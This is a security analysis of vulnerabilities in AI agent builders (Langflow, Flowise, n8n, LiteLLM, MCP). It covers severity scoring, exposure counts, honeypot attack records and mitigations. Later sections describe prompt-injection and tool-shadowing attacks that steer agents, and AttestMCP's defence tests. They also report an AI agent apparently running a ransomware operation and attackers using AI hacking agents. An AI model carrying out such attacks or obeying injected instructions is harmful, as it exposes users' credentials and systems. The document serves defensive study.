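Three other systems provide information that the CVSS base score does not. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability, from 0 to 1, that attackers will exploit a flaw within the next 30 days. The Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) list from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) contains flaws that attackers have already exploited. Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) is a decision tree that helps an organisation choose an action, such as updating at once or waiting for the next routine update.

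The CVSS score for CVE-2025-3248 stayed the same while these signals changed, as its history in OpenCVE's *Langflow < 1.3.0 Unauthenticated RCE via /api/v1/validate/code* (2025) and GCVE's later record show.

| | 8 April 2025 | 5 May 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVSS | 9.8 | 9.8 | 9.8 |
| SSVC: exploitation | None | Active | Active |
| SSVC: automatable | No | Yes | Yes |
| SSVC: technical impact | Total | Total | Total |
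| CISA's list | Not listed | Listed | Listed, with known ransomware use |

CISA supplies these SSVC values, but to reach a decision an organisation has to combine them with what it knows about its own server, such as how much of its work depends on that server. The same flaw could therefore need different responses in the support bot and in a test installation with no real data.

The change from "no" to "yes" for automatable was a change in CISA's assessment, since the flaw itself had stayed the same. The attack needed one web request and no account, so it was easy to automate from the start. Likewise, "none" for exploitation meant that CISA knew of no attacks on 8 April, which is weaker than evidence that there were none.

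CISA gave users until 26 May 2025, three weeks after it listed the flaw, to apply the vendor's mitigations, or to stop using the product if none were available. Such deadlines bind US federal civilian agencies, and other organisations can adopt them voluntarily. A listing is good evidence that a flaw is urgent, but waiting for one before responding is risky. Langflow had released its fix on 31 March, so an administrator who waited for the listing would have left the server unpatched for five weeks.

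EPSS might have filled that gap, but the available scores come from later. OpenCVE records a rise from 0.927 to 0.931 in July 2025. Shodan's *Vulnerability Details CVE-2025-3248* gives 0.914, and GCVE's record gives 0.9999 for 23 July 2026. The flaw had been on CISA's list since May 2025, so the differences reflect changes in the prediction model or its data rather than the first sign of attacks. A forecast of exploitation adds little once attackers are known to be using a flaw.

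EPSS also estimates the chance that a vulnerability will be exploited anywhere, not on a particular server. A Langflow vulnerability therefore has the same EPSS score on an installation that only its owner can reach as on one open to the public internet.

Shodan's *Vulnerability Details CVE-2025-8943* lists an EPSS value of 0.865 for the missing login in Flowise. This flaw and Langflow's both have a CVSS score of 9.8 and EPSS values in the top 1% of all vulnerabilities, so neither measure helps much in deciding which server to update first.

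SSVC separates some cases better than CVSS does. CVSS rates the Flowise flaw, CVE-2026-40933, slightly higher than Langflow's, at 9.9 against 9.8. But when CISA assessed the Flowise flaw on 22 April 2026, it recorded that the attack had been publicly demonstrated, could not be automated and had total impact. That attack also required an account. The Langflow attack could be automated and needed no account, and attackers were already using it. An administrator with both products and time for one update should have started with Langflow, unless the Flowise server gave accounts to the public.

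### Proposals for scoring agents

The same flaw can do more harm in an agent than in a passive program. In OWASP's example, a database flaw with a score of 8.0 exposes data in a reporting tool, but an agent might read the data, interpret it and email it to a competitor without anyone's approval. *CORTEX* (2025), a proposal for rating the risk of AI systems, criticises CVSS for having no adjustments specific to AI. Westcott (2026), in *AI Risk Scoring Frameworks*, argues that methods built around CVE records were not designed for agents.

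OWASP's answer is AIVSS, a scoring system now at version 0.8. It takes a CVSS 4.0 score and adds an uplift for the agent's abilities. An assessor rates ten factors at 0, 0.5 or 1:

- acting without human approval
- the power of its tools
- control through natural language
- use of information about its surroundings
- unpredictable behaviour
- decisions that nobody can trace
- memory between sessions
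- changing identities or roles
- work with other agents
- changing its own code or settings

The formulas are short:

```
Uplift = (10 − CVSS) × (sum of factors / 10) × threat multiplier
AIVSS  = (CVSS + Uplift) × mitigation factor
```

The threat multiplier is 1.00 for a flaw under attack, 0.97 if a working demonstration exists and 0.50 if the flaw is only theoretical. The mitigation factor is 1.00 for weak or absent protection, 0.83 for partial protection and 0.67 for strong protection. In OWASP's example of the hijacked agent, the factors add up to 9, so the uplift is 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.97, or 0.52, which raises the score from 9.4 to 9.9.

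That small rise shows a weakness in the adjustment when it is applied to flaws in agent builders. The CSV agent's score can rise from 9.2 to at most 10.0, even if every factor is at its maximum and attackers are using the flaw, so it remains critical after the adjustment. OWASP advises assessors to treat scores within the same severity band as equal, which means the ten additional judgements don't change this flaw's priority.

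When a flaw's CVSS score is low, the uplift can make up most of the final score. OWASP describes a CVSS score of 2.1 that becomes 7.1, and takes this as a sign that the agent's freedom is the main problem. It recommends restricting the agent's tools and autonomy, because patching alone would "not materially reduce AIVSS risk". The advice is good, but the reasoning confuses the severity of the flaw with the general danger of the agent. A patched flaw no longer has a severity to rate, yet the formula would give a powerful agent a high score even with a CVSS input of 0.

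The examples also count some dangers twice. The hijacked agent's CVSS vector has high ratings for damage to other systems because the agent can reach internal development tools. AIVSS then adds a full point for the agent's powerful tools and another for its connections to other agents. CVSS 4.0's ratings for damage to other systems already cover much of what AIVSS was meant to add.

Mitigation affects the score much more than the ten factors do. Strong protection lowers the hijacked agent's score from 9.9 (critical) to 6.6 (medium). OWASP says its consensus process set the lowest mitigation multiplier, 0.67, provisionally and that the value needs testing against real deployments. Assessors must show that their protection works before they claim a reduction, which is sensible given how often filters in Flowise failed.

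A more basic objection is that OWASP's AIVSS formula adds to a CVSS score and multiplies the result, although CVSS scores are ranks. *AIVSS Maturity and Prioritization*, the documentation of a tool based on the same ten factors, points out that the distance from 2 to 5 is not the same as the distance from 4 to 7. The tool therefore sorts flaws into groups and does no arithmetic with their scores. OWASP itself accepts that AIVSS scores are ranks and forbids averaging them. CVSS also calculates with constants, but its designers fitted them to expert rankings of real vulnerabilities, and AIVSS has no comparable calibration so far.

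Changes to the formula between versions support this objection. *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), a security analysis of an agent payment protocol, used AIVSS version 0.5, which averaged the CVSS score with the sum of the agent factors. In one case, accounting for the dangers of an agent lowered the score from 8.9 to 6.3 and the rating from high to medium. The factors in that case must have added up to about 4, and version 0.8's formula gives 9.3 for the same inputs. An administrator comparing two AIVSS reports has to know which version each one used.

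OWASP also makes the AIVSS inputs optional when reporting a score and treats the single number as the result, whereas FIRST requires a vector with every CVSS score. A reader who sees only 9.9 can't tell whether it describes a severe flaw in a simple agent, which calls for a patch, or a moderate flaw in a powerful agent, which calls for fewer tools. The ten factors would be more useful as a separate list beside an unchanged CVSS score. FIRST's rules for extending CVSS 3.1 follow this approach by putting new metrics in a separate vector string.

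OWASP's project is also drafting an SSVC decision tree for agents. The tree could include questions about whether a stranger can send text to the agent, whether its tools can run code, and whether a person approves each action. The shop would learn more about its support bot from the answers than from a more precise score.

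## How exposure and attacks are measured

A severity score doesn't measure how many servers have a flaw or how often attackers use it. Security organisations publish figures on both, but figures that look alike can measure different things. Censys' *December 22 Advisory* (2025) reported 103,476 "potentially vulnerable" n8n servers, which included every n8n server the scanning company recognised, even those already patched. In March 2026 the website Anti-Abuse reported about 24,700 unpatched n8n servers, citing the Shadowserver Foundation, a non-profit that tracks malicious activity on the internet. The difference between the two figures therefore doesn't show that owners patched three quarters of the servers in three months.

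### From exposed to compromised

An exposed instance is an installation that responds to requests from the public internet, whether or not it is vulnerable. An attacker can break in only if several other conditions also hold. The table shows how these conditions apply to the shop's server, assuming it runs Flowise 3.0.5, the version that executed connector settings as code.

| Count | What has to be true of a server | The shop's server |
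|---|---|---|
| Exposed | It answers requests from the public internet | Customers can open the support bot at home |
| Affected | It runs a version with the flaw | It runs version 3.0.5 |
| Reachable | An attacker can meet the flaw's conditions on this server | An outsider has copied one of the shop's API tokens |
| Attacked | Someone has tried to use the flaw against it | Its log contains a request with harmful settings |
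| Compromised | The attempt worked | The attacker's code ran and could read the shop's passwords |

Scanners can count exposed servers fairly well and roughly estimate how many are affected by a flaw. Outsiders usually can't tell whether an attacker could reach the flaw, because that depends on facts they can't check, such as who holds a token. Only the servers' owners could count attacks and break-ins, and they may not notice them or may prefer not to disclose them.

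The counts don't always shrink from one row to the next. Attackers often send the same request to every address they find, so they also attack patched servers. An imported flow can also compromise a server that isn't exposed.

### How scanners recognise a product

Censys, Shodan and similar services send requests to addresses across the internet and store the replies in a searchable database. To count the servers running a product, a researcher must know what the product's replies look like. Criminal IP, another scanning service, identifies n8n by the title of its web page and the editor files that the page loads. A server that sends this page may still require a login.

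Hou, Han and colleagues (2025) describe the method in more detail in *Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild*. They measured the exposure of 15 tools for running or using language models, though not Flowise, Langflow or n8n. For each tool, they listed features such as its usual port (the numbered channel on which a program receives network traffic), its page title and distinctive text in its replies. They then searched for these features in FOFA, a service like Censys. To check the searches, they tried them on known installations and reviewed a sample of the results by hand. To find Ollama, a program that runs models on the user's own hardware, they searched for its name together with port 11434.

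By 20 April 2025 they had found 320,102 services, including 155,423 copies of Ollama. The number of separate machines is probably lower, because Open WebUI, which accounts for 37,242 of the services, often runs alongside Ollama, so one machine can appear twice. The total also includes 24,531 Jupyter notebooks and 4,526 pages built with FastAPI, two general programming tools that people also use for work without language models.

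Reading a server's version is harder than recognising which product it runs, because only some servers publish their version in the page's code or in a reply that needs no login. A search for old versions therefore misses any vulnerable server whose version the scanner couldn't read.

Shadowserver labels each address with the CVE identifiers of the flaws it detects there, and counts unique addresses. One of its n8n charts combines seven flaws. An unpatched server could have all seven labels, so adding up the totals for each flaw would count it seven times.

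### Duplicates, decoys and private networks

The same installation can be reachable at several addresses. In Hou and colleagues' data, Amazon hosted the most services, followed by Cloudflare and Akamai, which often forward traffic to servers elsewhere. More than 210,000 of the services had no valid domain name, which makes it harder to tell whether two addresses belong to the same owner.

Decoy servers, which security researchers set up to attract attacks, also raise the count because a good decoy looks just like a real server running an old version. They have little effect on n8n's six-figure totals but could distort the count for a product with only a few hundred vulnerable servers.

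Private networks, by contrast, lower scan counts, because a scanner can't reach a server behind a company's firewall. Wiz's *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure* cites a count made inside cloud accounts, in which 90% of cloud environments run self-hosted AI software. Such a count can include private servers, but this one covers all kinds of AI software and doesn't show how much of it is exposed.

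### What the n8n figures count

Censys' December search specified only the product name and didn't filter by the versions that the advisory listed as affected by CVE-2025-68613, the escape from n8n's expression sandbox. Underhill (2025) presented all the servers the search found as "at risk" in *103K n8n Automation Instances at Risk From RCE Flaw*, but also pointed out that an attacker needs valid credentials.

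In January 2026 Censys published a count for CVE-2026-21858, a flaw that lets strangers read files on the server through certain forms. Censys included only servers running n8n versions before 1.121.0 and found 26,512. Cybersecurity Dive reported Shadowserver's estimate for the same flaw, which was more than 105,000 vulnerable servers out of over 230,000. TechRadar's *Thousands of n8n instances under threat from top security issue* reported that this estimate had fallen to 59,559 by 11 January 2026.

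| Figure | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 103,476 | n8n servers of any version, December 2025 | Censys |
| 26,512 | n8n servers before version 1.121.0, January 2026 | Censys |
| Over 230,000 | n8n servers of any version, January 2026 | Shadowserver, in Cybersecurity Dive |
| Over 105,000, then 59,559 | Servers vulnerable to CVE-2026-21858, January 2026 | Shadowserver, in Cybersecurity Dive and TechRadar |
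| Over 24,700 | Servers unpatched against CVE-2025-68613, early February 2026 | Shadowserver, in Anti-Abuse |

Shadowserver's count fell from 105,000 to 59,559 in only a few days. Some owners surely updated after the flaw became public on 7 January, but 45,000 updates in a few days seems unlikely, especially since n8n had released the fix in November. More likely, Shadowserver changed its test or removed duplicates.

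Shadowserver's later figure is still more than twice Censys' count for the same flaw. The choice of versions can't explain the gap, because Censys searched for all versions before 1.121.0, including those before 1.65.0, which don't have the flaw. Shadowserver's total for all n8n servers is also about 2.2 times Censys', so the vulnerable share is about 26% in both sets of data. This match could be partly luck, since each share combines counts from different days.

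The two flaws affect nearly the same versions, so the change over time is best measured using Shadowserver's data alone. Its count fell by 59%, from 59,559 in January to about 24,700 in early February, though this comparison assumes that its tests for the two flaws are similar. Owners seem to have updated quickly, but less completely than comparing the February count with Censys' 103,476 would suggest.

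These figures don't show how many servers an attacker could break into. According to Rapid7's *Ni8mare and N8scape flaws among multiple critical vulnerabilities affecting n8n*, CVE-2026-21858 affects only certain flows that use forms, and a server's version number doesn't show whether it has one. Exploiting CVE-2025-68613 requires an account that can edit flows. Rapid7 also describes a published attack that combines the two flaws. On an old server with a suitable form, a stranger could use the first to gain administrator access and the second to run code.

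### Flowise and Langflow

SecurityWeek's *Critical Flowise Vulnerability in Attacker Crosshairs* reports that VulnCheck found between 12,000 and 15,000 Flowise servers exposed on the public internet. The article states that it is unclear what share of them run a vulnerable version. VulnCheck's Caitlin Condon said the number gives attackers "plenty of targets", which is true only if many owners had not installed version 3.0.6.

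Hou and colleagues tested samples large enough for a margin of error of five percentage points at 95% confidence. By the standard formula, about 385 randomly chosen servers are enough for that, even when the population is very large. If most Flowise servers publish their version, a few hundred ordinary requests would give a useful estimate of the share that is vulnerable.

For Langflow, the available figure covers only vulnerable servers. *Same Target, Different Playbooks* (Reiter, Menjivar and Garrity, 2026) reports "hundreds" that are still online. Sysdig had inferred a large number of exposed servers from Langflow's 145,000 GitHub stars in *CVE-2026-33017* (2026), but a star is only a bookmark, and people who star a project may never install it.

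### OX's step from 7,000 to 200,000

In its announcement about MCP's stdio transport, OX Security reports more than 7,000 publicly accessible servers and up to 200,000 vulnerable instances, but gives no calculation connecting the two figures. The larger figure implies about 28 undetected installations for every one that a scan detected.

The 7,000 figure is a count of exposed servers. A scan can't find stdio MCP servers directly, because they open no network port. It could have found MCP servers that use the web transport, or platforms such as Langflow that start stdio programs behind their own web pages, but OX doesn't specify which. MCP servers on the web transport would be weak evidence, because that transport doesn't require the client to start a program. Platforms would be better evidence, but a scan still couldn't determine whether a stranger can change their connector settings.

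OX also cites 150 million downloads, but this figure can't be reliably converted into a number of installations because automated systems often download the same package again for every test or update. At 750 downloads per installation, it would correspond to 200,000 installations, and at 75, to two million. OX gives no reason in its announcement to prefer either rate.

The count also depends on what "vulnerable" means. Many stdio servers run on the personal computer of someone who chose the program, and by Obsidian Security's test these are not vulnerable. More than 200,000 computers may well run stdio servers, but OX's figures don't establish how many of them let a less trusted person choose the program. VentureBeat's headline nevertheless referred to "200,000 MCP servers". OX's strongest evidence covers far fewer systems. Its researchers ran commands on six live platforms, which showed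 that the flaws there were reachable.

### How decoys record attacks

Nobody has a legitimate reason to use a decoy, so almost every request it receives comes from a scanner or an attacker. Some decoys only imitate a product, but VulnCheck's Langflow decoys are real installations with known flaws. One ran version 1.6.9 with automatic login switched on.

Reiter and colleagues counted more than 15,000 successful attempts to exploit three Langflow flaws on these decoys. The attempts succeeded because VulnCheck had left the flaws open, so the count doesn't measure how often attacks succeed elsewhere. The count is also many times the number of vulnerable Langflow servers that VulnCheck found online, so attackers probably broke into the same decoys repeatedly.

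Counting addresses instead of attempts can overstate the number of attackers. In 48 hours, Sysdig recorded attacks from six addresses on CVE-2026-33017, which lets strangers run code through Langflow's public flows. Four of the addresses sent identical code within 35 minutes, and the other two sent stolen data to the same server. Sysdig thinks a single operator was probably behind each group, so the six addresses may represent only two attackers.

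CrowdSec's *CVE-2026-33497* (2026) reports attempts from 275 IP addresses to exploit another Langflow flaw between 19 and 31 August 2026. That flaw exposes the key Langflow uses to sign login tokens. CrowdSec had been watching for such requests since 3 August and saw none until the 19th, but VulnCheck had already listed the flaw as exploited on 11 August. Such dates can differ because each network detects only the attacks that reach it.

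### When the attacks began

VulnCheck's decoys first recorded an attack through CVE-2025-59528, a flaw in a `Function()` line in Flowise, in April 2026. Security Affairs' *Attackers exploit critical Flowise flaw CVE-2025-59528 for remote code execution* traces the activity to a single Starlink IP address. Flowise had released a fix more than six months earlier. The first attack happened by April at the latest, but attackers may have used the flaw earlier without touching one of VulnCheck's decoys.

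Langflow's administrators had far less time to respond to CVE-2026-33017. The advisory appeared on the evening of 17 March 2026, and Sysdig recorded the first attack 20 hours later. No attack code was public on GitHub, but the advisory gave the vulnerable address and described how to inject code through it. The attack also needed only one request and no account, whereas the advisory for the Flowise flaw described an attacker with an API token. This difference may partly explain the gap between 20 hours and six months.

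The public evidence for n8n is thinner. CISA added CVE-2025-68613 to its list of exploited flaws on 11 March 2026 and gave federal agencies until 25 March to act, according to GCVE. Anti-Abuse notes that CISA published no technical details of the attacks. The security company Intel 471 links the flaw to Zerobot, a network of hijacked machines. Intel 471's researchers confirmed that the attack works on their own n8n server, but this test doesn't show how many servers Zerobot took over.

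Langflow has appeared on CISA's list much more often. The table compares the dates that Reiter and colleagues give for CISA's list with those they give for VulnCheck's own list of exploited flaws.

| Langflow flaw | Listed by VulnCheck | Listed by CISA | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-3248, code validator without a login | 12 April 2025 | 5 May 2025 | 23 days |
| CVE-2025-34291, session theft by another website | 23 January 2026 | 21 May 2026 | 118 days |
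| CVE-2026-0770, code from an untrusted source | 14 February 2026 | 21 July 2026 | 157 days |
| CVE-2026-33017, code in public flows | 19 March 2026 | 25 March 2026 | 6 days |
| CVE-2026-55255, authorisation bypass | 26 June 2026 | 7 July 2026 | 11 days |
| CVE-2026-9198, automatic login and code validation | 4 August 2026 | 4 August 2026 | None |

By mid-August, VulnCheck had listed six Langflow flaws that CISA had not, which is another reason for administrators not to wait for CISA before updating.

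On 30 August, VulnCheck's decoys in the UK recorded more than 50 attempts within a few hours to exploit CVE-2026-0768, a flaw in Langflow's code validator. The advisory for the flaw had been public since January. Holm Security's *Cybercriminals are hijacking Langflow servers for cloud keys* puts the total at more than 360 attempts by 1 September, from about 20 addresses in six countries.

In one week in mid-September, the monitoring company GreyNoise counted 3,968 attempts to exploit the Langflow vulnerability CVE-2025-3248 and 4,770 to exploit another, CVE-2026-0770, according to a post collected by Intruder. GreyNoise found these attempts within ordinary mass scanning, so Langflow had become a routine target for automated tools. eSecurity Planet's *Critical Langflow Flaw Under Attack* (2026) reported further attempts in October.

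### What the intruders wanted

Most of the intruders looked for credentials first. The most thorough intruder in Sysdig's March decoys copied the server's environment variables, searched for database files, and read the files where applications store secrets. The intruders in the August attacks wanted Langflow's signing key and administrator login, keys for OpenAI's models and Amazon's cloud, and keys for logging in to other machines. The Hacker News' *Attackers Exploit Critical Langflow and Rails Flaws in Credential-Probing and C2 Activity* (2026) also describes credential probing.

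Encrypting the keys stored on a server doesn't necessarily protect them. In November, posts collected by Intruder described an attacker who broke into a VulnCheck decoy through CVE-2025-3248, looked for the AI and cloud keys stored in Langflow, and found a way to decrypt them. Microsoft had linked the attacker's address to a campaign in which an AI agent searched GitHub for leaked secrets.

Reiter and colleagues followed two intruders over several weeks. One got into a decoy eight days after VulnCheck set it up, installed a remote-control program, and later ran a script that collected credentials and sent them out in about 20 seconds. The other installed a cryptominer, which uses the victim's computer to earn cryptocurrency. This intruder then switched off the system's audit log, returned through a second flaw, and used the machine to look for more targets.

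Wiz ran decoys of Flowise, Langflow and several related products for 90 days and recorded attacks made through an MCP connector's settings. LiteLLM lets users test an MCP server before saving its settings, and the test starts whatever program the settings name. Attackers named a program that started a cryptominer and then responded like a working MCP server, so the test appeared to succeed. CISA added the LiteLLM flaw, CVE-2026-42271, to its list in June 2026. Flowise's "Available Actions" menu also starts a program before anyone saves the flow, a kind of design that attackers already know how to exploit.

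Attackers also tried prompt injection on Wiz's decoys, including Flowise. They tried to make an agent run a command that contacted a server they controlled, which would prove that the agent could run commands. Wiz didn't capture the prompts, so it inferred their likely form from the programs that the agents started.

Keys for language models are worth stealing because the owner pays for their use. VPN Central's *Hackers Exploit Langflow Flaw to Steal AWS Keys and Build NATS-Based Botnet* describes intruders who took Amazon keys from a Langflow server and tested what the keys allowed, possibly to gain access to models. Some attackers use models through an exposed server instead of stealing the key. Zenity's *Proof Over Prediction* reports that one group had used up its paid credits and was running five AI agents through an exposed decoy. Another group used a decoy to run an AI hacking agent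 against a real French online shop. An intruder on a decoy Flowise server run by the security company Sekoia stole the credentials and then tried to use the bot as an assistant for further attacks.

### What a decoy can't show about real victims

The keys on a decoy are usually worthless or fake, so a theft shows what the intruder wanted but not how much the same theft would have harmed a real company. Some researchers plant keys that raise an alarm when someone uses them, which reveals the thief's next step. A decoy has no employees, so researchers can't use it to measure how long a real company takes to notice a break-in.

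Decoys mostly attract attackers who search the whole internet for easy targets. Someone who sends the shop's employee a harmful flow, or hides instructions in a supplier's table, has no reason to contact a decoy. Decoy reports that don't mention such attacks are therefore weak evidence that the attacks are rare. The companies that run the decoys also sell protection, and they choose which intrusions to describe.

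In *JADEPUFFER*, Clark (2026) of Sysdig describes an attack that went beyond the first server. The attacker entered that server, which ran Langflow, through CVE-2025-3248 more than a year after the flaw was fixed. The server was probably a decoy, since Clark mentions planted text and a confined environment. The attacker searched it for keys to OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek and Gemini models, cloud credentials, database passwords and cryptocurrency wallets, and copied Langflow's database.

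From there the attacker turned to a separate production server belonging to a real victim. The attacker encrypted 1,342 configuration records, deleted the originals and left a ransom demand. The program displayed the encryption key once on the attacker's screen but didn't save or send it, so the victim couldn't have recovered the records even by paying. Clark concludes that an AI agent ran the operation. The attack code contained explanations of its steps, and in one case a working correction followed a failed login within 31 seconds.

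The attacker logged in to the victim's database with the administrator's password. Sysdig did not see how the attacker got the password, so it may not have come from the Langflow server. The attack code included a comment that the attacker had already copied the data to another server, but Sysdig found no evidence of this.

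## What reduces the risk

To exploit an agent builder, an intruder needs a feature that runs code, a way to use that feature, something useful that the code can reach, and data or credentials worth taking. Each control removes or limits one of these. Removing the feature is the most reliable control, but it also takes the most away from users.

### Removing the ability to run code

If a platform only needs to read settings, it should parse them strictly as data. Users lose very little from this, since Flowise's connector and Langflow's validator both kept working after they were repaired this way. But parsing can't secure a connector whose purpose is to start a program.

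Switching off the stdio transport, as Flowise Cloud does, removes that ability too. On other Flowise servers, the setting is `CUSTOM_MCP_PROTOCOL=sse`. The drawback is that somebody has to run every tool as a web service. Gumloop, an agent builder that doesn't support stdio, requires custom MCP servers to use HTTPS and be reachable from the public internet. If the shop had written a small tool for its stock list, it would have to give that tool a public address and protect it with a login.

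Attackers can use either code blocks or command blocks to execute code, so administrators should also disable any of these blocks that their flows don't use. According to AlternativeTo's *n8n 2.0 enhances security, speeds up automation workflows & simplifies production updates* (2025), n8n 2.0 disables nodes that allow arbitrary commands. The Telegram template that Fendley and colleagues hijacked relied on such a node, so the template should no longer work on a new installation until an administrator enables the node.

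An organization that needs local tools can restrict its connectors to approved packages. The administrator records the exact package, version and arguments, and flow authors choose from the list instead of typing a command. Flowise's list approved only the launcher, not the package it fetched. Fixing the version also keeps a package from changing after its review. However, Maloyan and Namiot (2026) found in *Breaking the Protocol* that 73% of the 127 MCP server installation guides they surveyed contain instructions to run software directly from a GitHub address without verifying it.

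The administrator then has to review every update, and known flaws stay in the package until the review is done. n8n 3.0, now in early access, applies a milder form of this control. By default it blocks community packages that n8n hasn't verified, and n8n's *v3.0 Breaking changes* warns that those already installed will stop loading. Approval also works poorly for a tool that runs elsewhere, because the delivery company can change its parcel tracker at any time after the shop reviews it.

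### Reducing who can use it

Reserving connector settings for administrators keeps the feature but takes it away from ordinary accounts. LiteLLM, the gateway to many language models, did this after OX Security reported CVE-2026-30623. Dholakia and Jaffer (2026), in *Security Update*, describe four changes:

- LiteLLM accepts only seven launchers, unless the administrator adds others.
- It checks the launcher when someone submits new settings.
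- It checks again just before it starts the program, which catches settings saved by older versions.
- Only administrators can use the two addresses that test an MCP server before anyone saves it.

The seven launchers include npx, Python and Docker, so the list has the same weakness as Flowise's. The role requirement provides most of the protection. According to Safety's *LiteLLM* (2026), the address for saving an MCP server already had this requirement, but the test addresses, which could start the same programs, did not. Developers can avoid such gaps by sending every request that can start a new program through one shared check.

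Employees who used to test their own connectors now have to ask an administrator. This restriction also depends on the rest of the role system. CraftedSignal, a service that collects security reports, lists CVE-2026-47101, a flaw that let ordinary LiteLLM users create keys that bypassed their role and potentially gain full administrator rights. The flaw affected versions before 1.83.14, so 1.83.7, the first stable release to restrict connector testing, still left ordinary users a way to reach it.

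Removing the platform's public address shuts out strangers who scan the internet, but customers still need to reach the support bot's chat. The shop can put a reverse proxy (a server that receives outside requests and forwards selected ones) in front of the platform, let it forward only chat messages, and keep the canvas and its settings on a private network. Employees who work from home then need a secure connection to that network. This setup doesn't stop a harmful chat message or an attack through an employee's browser.

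Asking employees for approval before an imported flow starts a program takes only a click, but it works only if they can judge the program from its name and source. n8n 3.0 removes the editor's option to import a flow from a web address, but users can still import a stranger's flow from a file or by pasting its text.

### Limiting what the code can reach

A tool server that runs as a separate process under its own user account can't read files that belong to the platform's account, if the administrator has set the permissions correctly. A container also gives the server a separate file system, so a flaw in the server would expose the container's files and not the platform's database. Containers share the host's kernel, the core of the operating system that controls the hardware. A virtual machine has its own kernel, so it is harder to escape from, but it starts more slowly and uses more memory.

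None of these measures helps if the administrator makes the secrets accessible again. A container with access to the platform's data folder and the organization's whole network isolates very little. Access to Docker's control interface is especially dangerous, because a program that can start containers at will can usually take over the host. It is safer to have a separate service start the containers, so that the platform never gets that access.

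n8n's task runners are a current example of process separation. They execute the JavaScript and Python that users write in the Code node. If the support bot uses a Code node to tidy the delivery company's dates, n8n submits the task to a broker, a component inside n8n that distributes work. A runner collects the task, executes the code and sends back the result. It needs the dates but has no use for the mail password.

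How well a task runner is separated from n8n depends on its mode. In internal mode, n8n starts the runner on the same machine and under the same user account. n8n's *Set up task runners* calls this "insecure by design", because code that escapes the runner's restrictions has the same access as n8n, including to stored credentials. In external mode, the runner works in a separate container. Version 2.0 made runners the default, but in internal mode, so an installation that keeps the default is much less isolated than the announcement of version 2.0 suggested.

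External mode takes more work to operate. The runner's version has to match n8n's, and if an installation spreads flows over several workers, each worker needs its own runner container. *PSA* (2026), a user's post on the n8n forum, reports that a February upgrade of Node.js made every external runner crash at startup, so all Code node tasks timed out. Isolation can also break existing code. According to n8n's *v2.0 Breaking changes*, one helper function stopped working because the runners no longer allow text to be evaluated as code.

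Even in external mode, one task may be able to interfere with another. MITRE's *CVE-2026-27495* (2026) describes a sandbox escape that might let an attacker read or disturb other tasks on the same runner. If two departments share a runner, a Code node in one department's flow could expose the other's customer data. n8n fixed this escape in versions 1.123.22, 2.9.3 and 2.10.1. For further protection, n8n's *Harden task runners* recommends an unprivileged user account, a read-only file system, and a rule that stops code from reading system files that contain environment variables.

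Task runners also don't cover expressions, which the n8n server evaluates itself. Rapid7's *CVE-2026-65591* records a flaw that let a flow author run code as the n8n process through an expression, which an external runner would not have prevented. Since version 2.35.0, and 1.123.73 in the older series, n8n by default evaluates expressions in an isolate, a separate instance of the JavaScript engine with its own memory. The earlier escapes had made this stronger design necessary. n8n's *Expression engine* lists limits of five seconds per evaluation and 128 MiB of memory per isolate. Later versions added options to create isolates faster and to skip them for simple expressions, so isolates probably slow evaluation noticeably.

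### Reducing what a thief can use

Intruders on decoy servers mostly looked for credentials, which an administrator can make less useful to steal. The support bot's database account should only be able to read orders. A token that expires after a few minutes limits how long a thief can use a copy. Both measures add accounts and settings to maintain, and an intruder who still controls the server can wait for the next token.

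Storing passwords in a separate vault has the same limit, because the platform must be able to fetch them whenever the bot runs. Version 3.0 of n8n's enterprise edition gives every project editor access to external secrets by default, so a company that wants narrower access has to define its own roles before upgrading.

A small service between the bot and the mail server would protect the password better. The bot would request an email update about order 4471, and the service would look up the customer's address, log in and send it. An intruder could trigger such emails but couldn't read the password or choose the recipient. The shop would have to write this service and keep it secure.

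### AttestMCP and prompt injection

Maloyan and Namiot propose adding protection to MCP itself through an extension called AttestMCP. Under AttestMCP, each server presents a signed certificate that states its identity and the MCP features it may use. Servers also sign their messages so the client can detect altered or repeated ones. The client labels text with the server it came from and asks the user before passing data from one server to another.

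Maloyan and Namiot tested AttestMCP on 847 attack scenarios. Attacks succeeded in 52.8% of cases over ordinary MCP and in 12.4% with AttestMCP. They adapted 710 of the scenarios from InjecAgent and AgentDojo, two existing collections of prompt injection tests, and wrote the other 137 to target weaknesses in MCP. The agents ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, all released in 2024. They were connected to four servers, for files, Git, a database and Slack messages, and to a fifth that was hostile. AttestMCP added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds per message, which is negligible beside the half-second or more that a model takes to respond.

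The delay is not the main cost, however. A separate measurement shows how much ordinary work depends on passing data between servers.

| Data passing between tool servers | Successful attacks | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Always allowed | 61.3% | 94.2% |
| Allowed if the user agrees | 31.7% | 87.4% |
| Never allowed | 8.7% | 61.8% |

AttestMCP is supposed to ask the user for permission, but the reported success rate of attacks across servers is 8.7%, the same as under a complete ban. The paper doesn't explain why the rates match. If the main result relies on a ban, more than a third of ordinary tasks might fail. If it relies on users who read every request carefully, real users may do worse, and Maloyan and Namiot expect some to click "Allow" out of habit. They also didn't test attacks designed to get around AttestMCP.

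The experiment measured whether hostile text could steer a model, so its results have little bearing on code execution on an agent builder. AttestMCP would not have changed how Flowise parsed settings or whether Langflow required a login. It would also act too late against a malicious stdio program, which can present a certificate only after the client has started it. It is more relevant to attacks such as tool shadowing, in which one server's description redirects emails that another server sends.

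### Where current defences leave gaps

Most products for securing MCP also focus on hostile text. *MCP-DPT* (Rostamzadeh, Narula and colleagues, 2026) sorts 49 attacks by the layer that should stop them first, then assesses which of 13 defences are positioned to do so. It doesn't test the defences, so even those it lists may fail. One example from each layer shows how uneven the coverage is.

| Layer | Example attack | Defences that cover it, out of 13 |
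|---|---|---|
| Registries and supply chain | Tool poisoning | 11 |
| Model | Prompt injection | 8 |
| MCP server | Weak authentication | 2 |
| Host application, such as Flowise | Remote code execution | 1 |
| MCP client | Command execution | 1 |
| Network transport | Interception of messages | 1 |

MCP-Guard, a proxy that filters messages between the agent and its tools, is the only defence listed for both remote code execution and command execution. Its coverage is limited because Rostamzadeh and colleagues define remote code execution as an attacker persuading an agent to run code. That definition fits Flowise's CSV agent but not the connector settings in Flowise. Filtering tool messages would not have stopped Flowise from starting a program to fill a menu.

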